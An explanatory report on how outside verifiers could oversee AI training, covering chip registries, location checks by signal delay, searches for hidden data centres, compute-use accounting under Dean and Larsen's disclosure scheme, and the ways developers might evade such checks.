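# Compute controls and cleanroom evaluations for independent oversight of AI training

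## What outside oversight of AI training has to establish

In outside oversight of AI training, someone the developer does not control checks the developer's training work. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, usually a company. The verifier, who does the checking, is an auditor, a national regulator or, under a treaty, another state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a government may be unwilling to limit its own AI programme if it cannot confirm that rivals keep to the same limits.

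Researchers have proposed two kinds of tools for outside oversight of AI training. Compute controls are ways to count the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and to record or limit what those chips do. ("Compute" means computing work or the hardware that does it.) A cleanroom is a controlled environment where an evaluator's test runs on a developer's model and only agreed results leave.

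### What developers do with their chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Pre-training sets most of them. The developer splits text and other data into short pieces called tokens and has the model predict the next token trillions of times, while the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as solving maths problems or writing code. A grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running the model to produce output without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a user.

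These activities overlap on the hardware. Reinforcement learning needs huge numbers of attempts at tasks, and the model generates them by running inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, counts these attempts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. A verifier can therefore establish that a chip is running inference without knowing whether it is serving a customer or helping to train the next model.

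A large training run uses thousands of chips, often tens of thousands, for weeks or months. Fast cables join the chips into a cluster, because each one handles only part of the model or the data and must constantly exchange results with the others. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights. By the end, the developer has code, data, checkpoints and usage logs from the run that it can declare to a verifier.

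Developers use only part of their compute for the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between research and development and inference, and most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The split differs between companies. Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and it runs all its workloads on one shared pool of chips. A count of a developer's chips therefore gives an upper limit on its training but little information about the actual amount.

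### Completeness, accuracy and compliance

Suppose a developer gives a verifier a list of its clusters and an account of what ran on them. The verifier then has to establish whether the developer has declared all its significant compute (completeness), whether the declarations are true (accuracy), and whether the training, or the resulting model, meets the rule (compliance).

Baker and colleagues arrive at much the same questions by classifying the ways to break a rule. A violation can involve either declared or undeclared use of compute. If the use is declared, the declaration may be false, or it may be honest and the activity still forbidden. For example, a developer might openly list training data that contain prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody notices. Undeclared use can take place on clusters the verifier knows about or on clusters it doesn't. Ruling out each of these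 four cases is a subgoal, and a verifier that achieves all four has ruled out any large-scale violation of a single kind. Small violations of different kinds can still add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for each subgoal.

| Question | Subgoal | What the verifier confirms | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2.B | The developer has no hidden clusters | Chip registries, tracing chips from the factory, intelligence |
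| Completeness | 2.A | Known clusters did no unreported work | Usage records, power sensors, network taps, logs kept by the chips |
| Accuracy | 1.A | Declared work happened as described | Recomputation, network taps, records signed by the chips |
| Compliance | 1.B | Declared data, code and models have the required properties | Cleanroom evaluations |

(A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Recomputation means running part of a declared workload again to see whether it gives the recorded result.)

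Few instruments cover everything in the table. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic in and out of a data centre. This record can help detect unreported work in known clusters and provides raw evidence for checking accuracy and compliance, but the method does not cover hidden clusters. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports an experiment that used the electric current drawn by a chip to detect training on hardware declared as idle or doing inference. This method requires a sensor on each chip being checked. Even a perfect cleanroom evaluation covers less than either method, because it tests only the model the developer brought, and the developer may have trained another one.

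A developer with something to hide will choose the least guarded route. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system's chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance of success on its weakest subgoal. If a verifier would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, planners should assume it has about a 30% chance of catching a violation.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, extends the point to rules that aren't about compute. For example, to enforce a rule that a developer must wait some months before using a new model internally, the verifier has to know that no unmonitored chips are running the model, which is again a question of completeness. Lifland reports medium confidence in the overall argument, but this step looks hard to avoid, at least for rules that forbid an activity outright. A developer that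 only wants to prove something positive, such as that a particular model passed a particular test, needs to show much less.

The instruments in the table are mostly immature. Baker and colleagues sort the options into six layers: security features inside chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four subgoals on its own. But they expect violators to be able to get around the three technical layers until research has advanced substantially, and they consider it unclear how effective the three human layers are. They also distinguish compliance with a rule from the value of the rule. Even if a verifier proves that a model scored below some limit on a risk test, the test may be a poor measure of the danger.

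### Why oversight starts from compute

A verifier could try to track any of the inputs to training. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare data, algorithms, human talent and compute, and find compute the easiest to govern, for four reasons.

Compute is detectable, since a large run needs a large data centre with matching power and cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others off it and a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another, whereas a published algorithm can spread without limit. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC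 depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Ownership is fairly concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

Sastry and colleagues expect regulators to do some policing of how finished models are used, as they do with most products, but think this alone won't be enough for the gravest risks. One copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so it is hard to find, and if someone publishes or steals the weights, copies could be anywhere. Training a frontier model takes many more chips, so it is harder to hide.

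The case has limits, and its proponents concede several of them. Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and the relation between the two changes as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. Small specialised models can also be dangerous. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed compute limit will stay effective indefinitely, and see verification as a way to monitor the newest capabilities while others prepare defences. Finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone do not distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation. Each cloud provider's records cover only its own machines, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, rent most of their chips from several providers.

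### Why developers resist direct inspection

Developers have good reason not to let inspectors read their weights, data, code and logs, although that would be the most obvious check. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model without paying to train it, and the code and data would show a competitor how to build the next one. Facts about hardware are less sensitive. Baker and colleagues observe that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and think that declaring data centres could be similarly tolerable. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location or capacity can reveal other strategic information.

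Verifiers also have secrets to keep, because a developer who sees the test questions beforehand can prepare the model for them. Much of the technical work on oversight is meant to let each side check the other without reading its files, and it relies on three building blocks.

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a record that lets anyone detect later changes to the record. For example, a developer can give a verifier the fingerprint of a checkpoint while keeping the checkpoint itself. If the developer later reveals the checkpoint, the verifier recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the original. A match proves that the record hasn't changed since the commitment, but the record may have been false from the start.

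Attestation is a signed statement from hardware that identifies the software it is running. The chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, and the verifier checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer. The statement is only as reliable as the protection of the secret key, and the verifier still has to check whether the software does what it should.

Confidential computing uses secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas of a machine that the machine's owner cannot read. A developer can load a model and an evaluator can load a test, and each learns only the result of a program that both have read beforehand. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers this method already usable for some checks, but probably not secure against everything a state could try.

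### Measuring a training run

The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, present two ways to estimate it. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. The formula holds for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. For a model that uses only some of them at a time, only the active parameters count. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an official example with 3.8 billion parameters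 and 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the formula yields 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, matching the Commission's own figure.

The other estimate starts from the hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives it in this form:

compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. Training a dense model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would take a run of that size.

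With both estimates, a verifier can check whether a declaration is consistent. If the declared model accounts for 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the chips were busy for 69 million hours, then either utilisation was half the usual figure or the chips also did something else. The result depends on the verifier's assumptions. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer training in 8-bit could need half the chip-hours. Reinforcement learning adds the compute used to generate attempts, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and someone has to decide whether discarded attempts count towards the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that such ambiguities could create loopholes in any law that depends on a threshold.

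### A developer with a million chips

The running example is a hypothetical developer that has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and must declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP. Real thresholds vary. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. H100-equivalents put different chips on one scale. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

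The size is realistic. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.19 million H100 equivalents for Anthropic and just under 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory, both with wide error margins. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Completeness means that this developer has no chips beyond the million and has reported all the work done on that million. Accuracy means, among other things, that a block of chips declared as serving customers did serve them, and that a run declared at 8 × 10^25 FLOP did not pass the threshold. Since the rule requires only a declaration, checking compliance involves little more until a regulator attaches a condition, such as a test for weapons-related knowledge before release.

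Completeness is hard to establish from chip-hours alone. A million chips provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, and a run at the threshold uses 69 million of them, or 0.8%. To rule out one undeclared run, a verifier would have to account for more than 99% of the year's total. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, idle chips make up 7% of a company's compute. For the developer here, 7% of the year's chip-hours is enough for almost nine such runs, so the verifier also needs evidence that the chips reported as idle were idle.

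## Finding and counting AI chips

A developer could pass every check on its listed clusters while training a model on an unlisted one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: bringing newly made chips into monitored sites, finding existing undeclared chips, and stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules. They think that tracking new chips and policing monitored sites are feasible today, and that the search for hidden chips is most likely to fail.

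### From the factory to the data centre

A chip register is a list of AI chips with the owner and location of each. It is easiest to start at the factory, because few companies make the parts. TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. A verifier could also compare the number of finished chips with the memory makers' deliveries, since every chip of a given model carries the same amount of memory.

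The register then has to record every sale of the chip. A designer such as Nvidia often sells to a server manufacturer, which sells the finished server to a cloud company or a developer. If buyers and sellers both report each transfer, including resales, the verifier can look for transfers that only one of them reported. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* says that Bloomberg reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and that the manufacturer, Gigabyte, then confirmed they had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia. A register that ended with that sale would still list the servers in Malaysia.

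Inspectors can test a register in two directions. They can pick entries at random and look for the chips, which shows whether listed chips are missing. They can also pick racks at random and look up the serial numbers, which shows whether the building holds chips that nobody listed. Neither test requires a full count. If a share p of the entries is false, the chance that a random sample of n entries includes at least one false entry is:

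chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of entries are false, checking a random sample of 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If 5% are false, a sample of 59 gives the same chance. The calculation assumes that nobody moves chips to match the sample, so the timing of visits matters. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. A printed serial number is also weaker evidence than a signature made with a secret key inside the chip, because the number identifies only the label.

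Chips also leave the register when they fail or owners replace them. If an owner only has to report a chip as scrapped, the verifier loses track of hardware that may still work. Suppose the developer with a million chips wrote off 2% of them in a year. If those 20,000 chips still worked, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 145 days. The verifier would therefore want the manufacturer to take the chips back, or a witness to watch their destruction.

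### Locating a chip by signal delay

Between inspections, a verifier can check a chip's location over the network. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. The owner can't prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time, and the signature identifies the chip. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance:

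maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server. A circle of that radius covers about 7 million square kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away, but it could be in Malaysia, Thailand or much of Indonesia.

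The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance, because light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and routers and the chip itself take time to respond. Every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the circle's radius. Delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Timings from several servers narrow the chip's possible location to the area where their circles overlap.

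The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light covers that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so this accuracy requires nearby servers and very little unexplained delay. It is usually enough to identify the country, which is what export controls need, but not to show which of two data centres in the same city holds the chip.

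The method also assumes that the secret key is still inside the chip, because it locates whatever holds the key. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or somewhere else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes location checks as a low-cost way for owners to demonstrate that they still have their chips, and lists protection against physical tampering among the unsolved problems. Location checks may therefore be enough for an owner who wants to cooperate, but not for a state that wants to hide something and has laboratories capable of extracting the key.

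### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software

In early December 2026, the United States was close to requiring checks on exported AI chips. Eight members of the House of Representatives had introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

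The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the bill at length, shows that periodic on-site audits would count as well as signal timing under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. In that version, the requirement would start within a year of enactment, and the department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to impose them. The department could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but wouldn't have to. Eastland's sources say the bill changed little afterwards.

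Even a strict version would leave a large gap for oversight of AI training, because the committee's text covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. If the developer with a million chips kept them all in the United States, the Act would not help anyone count them.

Industry and lawmakers disagreed over whether tracking was feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements, though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

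Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is better evidence. It began as an opt-in service, and PC Guide's early report *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* described a feature that could indicate which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use it to confirm their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

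The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia's technical description, the program only reads data and doesn't change the machine's settings, which matters in the dispute over backdoors in chips. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the service also uses attestation to confirm daily that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. It can't do this for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays.

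According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the announcement did not give a starting date or the exact method for checking location in an audit. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's world total. It can help an operator account for its enrolled chips, but it provides no information about other chips or about who is renting them from abroad.

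### Searching for unregistered sites

Public information identifies the owners of most chips but the locations of far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI's catalogue of individual data centres includes only large, visible ones and accounts for 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, if one exists.

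Trade and financial records can narrow the search. Customs data show which companies import servers, and a verifier can compare those imports with the data centres each company has declared. Building permits and company documents may then lead to an address. As the Malaysian shipment shows, import records don't necessarily reveal where the hardware went next.

Satellite images can reveal a data centre through its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 MW of power and could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large chillers or cooling towers to remove the heat. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four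 below that level.

The table shows how the visible signs diminish as sites get smaller, and how long the H100s at each site would take to complete a training run at 40% utilisation.

| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 289 days | 3 days |
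| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 79 years | 289 days |

Power records provide a partly independent check. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, so a 10 MW load shows only that a site might be a data centre. The verifier also needs the electricity company's cooperation, and the company's records don't include power that a site generates for itself. Still, a building that looks ordinary from above may use an unusual amount of electricity, and combining power records with overhead imagery leaves fewer candidate sites than using either alone.

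Other sensors have narrower uses. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can refuse them entry to its airspace. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little, because the data exchanged during training stays on the cluster's internal network. Instruments that detect vibration or noise from cooling machinery can help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them nearby.

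People may know about a site that sensors miss. Builders, technicians, sales staff and researchers all see part of a large project, and a treaty could give inspectors the right to interview them. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or follow the movements of specialists. A separate US bill is meant to give whistleblowers protection and a reason to take the risk. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes awards of 10% to 30% of the fines collected, a ban on retaliation by employers, and a duty to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives. It deals with illegal exports, so an employee who reported a hidden but lawfully purchased cluster might not qualify. Human sources are also scarcer at sites too small for satellite images to be useful, because those sites employ fewer people.

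Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. They don't think anyone can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a 10 MW site can now hold well over 10,000 H100-equivalents.

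Their optimism about the other two tasks depends on drastic fallbacks. If chip tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few factories that make the chips, and if monitoring failed, they could cut the power to a site. The study leaves aside legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A government unwilling to close a factory or data centre would have to rely on tracking and monitoring methods that still have unsolved problems.

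### How accurate the count has to be

Suppose 5% of the hypothetical developer's million chips are missing from the register. At 40% utilisation, those 50,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. If 1% are missing, the 10,000 chips would take about 289 days. To rule out such a run within a year, no more than about 0.8% of the fleet can be missing, the same limit as for chip-hours. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would lower this limit.

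Fifty thousand H100s in one place would draw about 50 MW, so satellites would have a good chance of finding an unconcealed site. Ten thousand would be at the limit of what they could detect. Spreading the chips over several small sites would make them harder to find. Distance between sites slows the constant exchange of results between chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect better low-bandwidth training methods to reduce this problem.

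Lower thresholds require a much more complete count of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 10^24, a thousand unregistered chips could complete a prohibited run in 29 days, and the verifier would have to find a building with cooling equipment like a hotel's. The strictest proposal would require monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which is far too small a group to find by any method of searching from outside.

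A register that follows every chip from the factory could in principle count chips to within 1%, while public estimates of a company's chips have much wider margins of error. The 20.2 million chips already in the world are harder to count. Their owners would have to declare them when the register began, and a verifier could compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records and buyers' accounts. Earlier resales and losses would leave errors that nobody could fully correct. But if the register included every new chip, the number of undeclared chips could not grow and would fall as they wore out.

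The count also depends on which hardware has to be registered. According to O'Gara and colleagues, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. This small share helps keep a register manageable. They also report that some customers have bought gaming chips in large numbers and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude such consumer chips from their analysis, along with general-purpose processors. Registering every gaming chip would bring millions of ordinary buyers into the system, so a regulator might require reports only of bulk purchases or large installations.

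## Accounting for how computing time is used

A chip register tells a verifier how much computing a developer could do. To learn what the developer actually did, the verifier can treat chip-hours like money and ask for accounts that balance. Over any period:

chips × hours = training + experiments + inference + idle time + unexplained remainder

The developer with a million H100-equivalents must account for 336 million chip-hours every two weeks. The verifier takes the left side of the equation from the register and the first four items on the right from the developer's records. The remainder is the time those records don't cover. Some remainder is normal, because jobs crash before they write a record and clocks are out of sync, but a remainder as large as a training run might include an unrecorded run.

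Idle time needs its own evidence, such as maintenance records or the delivery dates of new racks. If the developer calculates idle time by subtracting all other recorded uses from capacity, the accounts will always add up to capacity, and any unrecorded job will be counted as idle time.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things a verifier could check today or soon. Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal describes how a company might produce accounts of its compute use and what role an auditor would play.

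### Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme

The scheme is meant to let AI companies slow down and prove that they have. Dean and Larsen want companies to shift compute from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research) by a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail. Accounting for how compute is used would be useful even if their forecast is wrong.

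The company starts by building a database with an entry for every job on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. The other fields depend on the type of job.

| Type of job | Responsible account | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets; links to jobs and AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
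| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key | The same, plus links to any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, number of tokens, transcript, link to the job it monitors |

Some customers have contracts under which the company keeps no copy of their text, so their entries have no transcript. An auditor can still see how many tokens these customers used, but not what the model was doing for them. A long training run may appear as many separate jobs, and an AI agent may start experiments that no employee asked for individually. An auditor can follow the links between entries to add these pieces together.

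Next, the company converts all its chip-hours to one unit, such as the H100-equivalent. The conversion ratio can change each activity's share of the total. Suppose a company uses 600,000 H100s for research and 174,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips for customers. Epoch AI counts one TPUv7 as 2.3 H100s, which puts research at 60% of the total. If one TPUv7 counted as 3 H100s, research would be about 53%, even though the chips were doing the same work. Dean and Larsen would therefore make companies publish their ratios.

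The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. The category includes training, data generation, experiments on algorithms and data, and any internal inference that supports these. They admit that they can't define the category precisely.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that experts would mostly apply in the same way and that still works when companies relabel their projects. Counting everything a company does as capabilities work would meet both conditions, but then the company couldn't use its remaining compute for safety research. As a compromise, they would rather include work that doesn't speed up AI progress than miss work that does, and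 they ignore activities that use very little compute.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that regulators will have great difficulty separating safety from capabilities research, because most projects will mix the two and the company knows far more about them than regulators do. Its plan avoids much of this sorting by requiring companies to publish the code and results of the work they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that counted capabilities research as safety research would pay for the work and then have to share it with its competitors. A drawback is that researchers may avoid using the company's best algorithms in safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant.

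After sorting, the company has a summary of the period. The table applies Dean and Larsen's invented example to the developer with a million chips.

| Use | Share | Chip-hours in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 215 million |
| Serving customers | 19% | 64 million |
| Serving customers, with the output also used for training | 2% | 7 million |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 13 million |
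| Other research and development | 4% | 13 million |
| Idle | 7% | 24 million |

Customer traffic used for training has its own line because the same computing time both serves customers and contributes to training. Adding it to the research line brings capabilities work to 66%. A verifier would also want a line for unexplained computing time, which the example lacks.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing such a summary every two weeks, with an account of the method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects not labelled as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute belonged to mislabelled projects, a sample of 30 would include at least one 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would drop to 45%. Readers would also have to recognise the mislabelled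 project from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen want the figures published where false reports carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so it must now report to investors. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from them. But Dean and Larsen expect companies to do much more internal checking if their chief executives are liable for the figures.

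The last step is the audit, which Lifland says must test both accuracy and completeness. The AI Futures Project would give auditors the same access as a privileged employee, so that they could check, for instance, that work logged as serving customers actually served them. It thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. An auditor can also compare the logs with records kept for other purposes, such as those of customer billing and electricity use. A company that reports using 64 million chip-hours to serve customers should have sold a matching number of tokens.

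### How much a 6% error leaves open

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong reasons to get round it. Their diagram marks seven points of attack. Two that worry them most are using compute outside the company's accounts and misclassifying capabilities research. A company can drift into either without anyone explicitly lying, by favouring whatever arrangement makes its numbers look best, so Dean and Larsen would have companies state outright that they are doing neither.

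They argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. The system exists only as a proposal, so this judgement is much weaker evidence than an error rate from trials. It also depends on a strong assumption about what auditors can detect. Unlogged jobs, outside compute, false idle time and mislabelled research can all occur together, and auditors would have to keep the total error within 6% even as the company's hardware, software and research methods change.

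Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. That would seriously breach a 15% cap, but it is still far below the 66% in the example without a cap, so a verifier could say with some confidence that the company had slowed down.

For the running example, where the rule covers single runs above 10^26 FLOP, a 6% gap is too large. It amounts to 60,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could complete such a run in about 48 days, or seven and a half of them in a year. Shorter reporting periods don't solve the problem, because a run spread over the whole year would use only 0.8% of the computing time in each fortnight.

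Sixty thousand chips scattered across idle spares and crashed jobs are much less useful for training than 60,000 connected chips that are free at the same time. An auditor looking for a large run could therefore concentrate on large connected blocks and demand stronger evidence for those. Meters inside the chips or taps on the network cables could supply a record that the developer did not write.

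Checking a company's promise can require more detail than published totals provide. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Smaller research continues in the meantime, UA.News reports. In Dean and Larsen's summary, pre-training and smaller capabilities experiments both count as capabilities research, so the published figure for that category might not change if the experiments expanded to use the free chips. An auditor could check the promise from individual log entries, because a flagship pre-training run would be hard to mistake for a small experiment.

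### What cloud providers can tell from their records

When a developer rents chips, the company that owns the chips also keeps records of their use. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies act as intermediaries between regulators and developers, much as governments require banks to identify their customers and keep records of payments. At a minimum, a cloud company has billing information and some technical data about how its hardware is used. Heim and colleagues conclude that this is probably enough to develop ways of recognising a workload's type and estimating how much compute it uses, without looking at the customer's code or data.

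A provider should be able to recognise an ordinary pre-training run from outside, because it uses chips differently from a model serving customers. A large pre-training run keeps thousands of connected chips busy for weeks at a fairly steady rate, with heavy traffic between them and regular bursts when the program saves a checkpoint. Serving customers takes smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with demand.

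Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because many of its chips run inference, as they would for customers. Unlike outputs served to customers, the model's attempts at tasks then go to chips that adjust the weights, and the new weights are sent back. A provider that looks at each group of chips separately could label most of the work as inference and miss the training. Heim and colleagues also say that making classification robust against deliberate evasion is an open problem. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who made heavy use of AI in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, likewise concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy.

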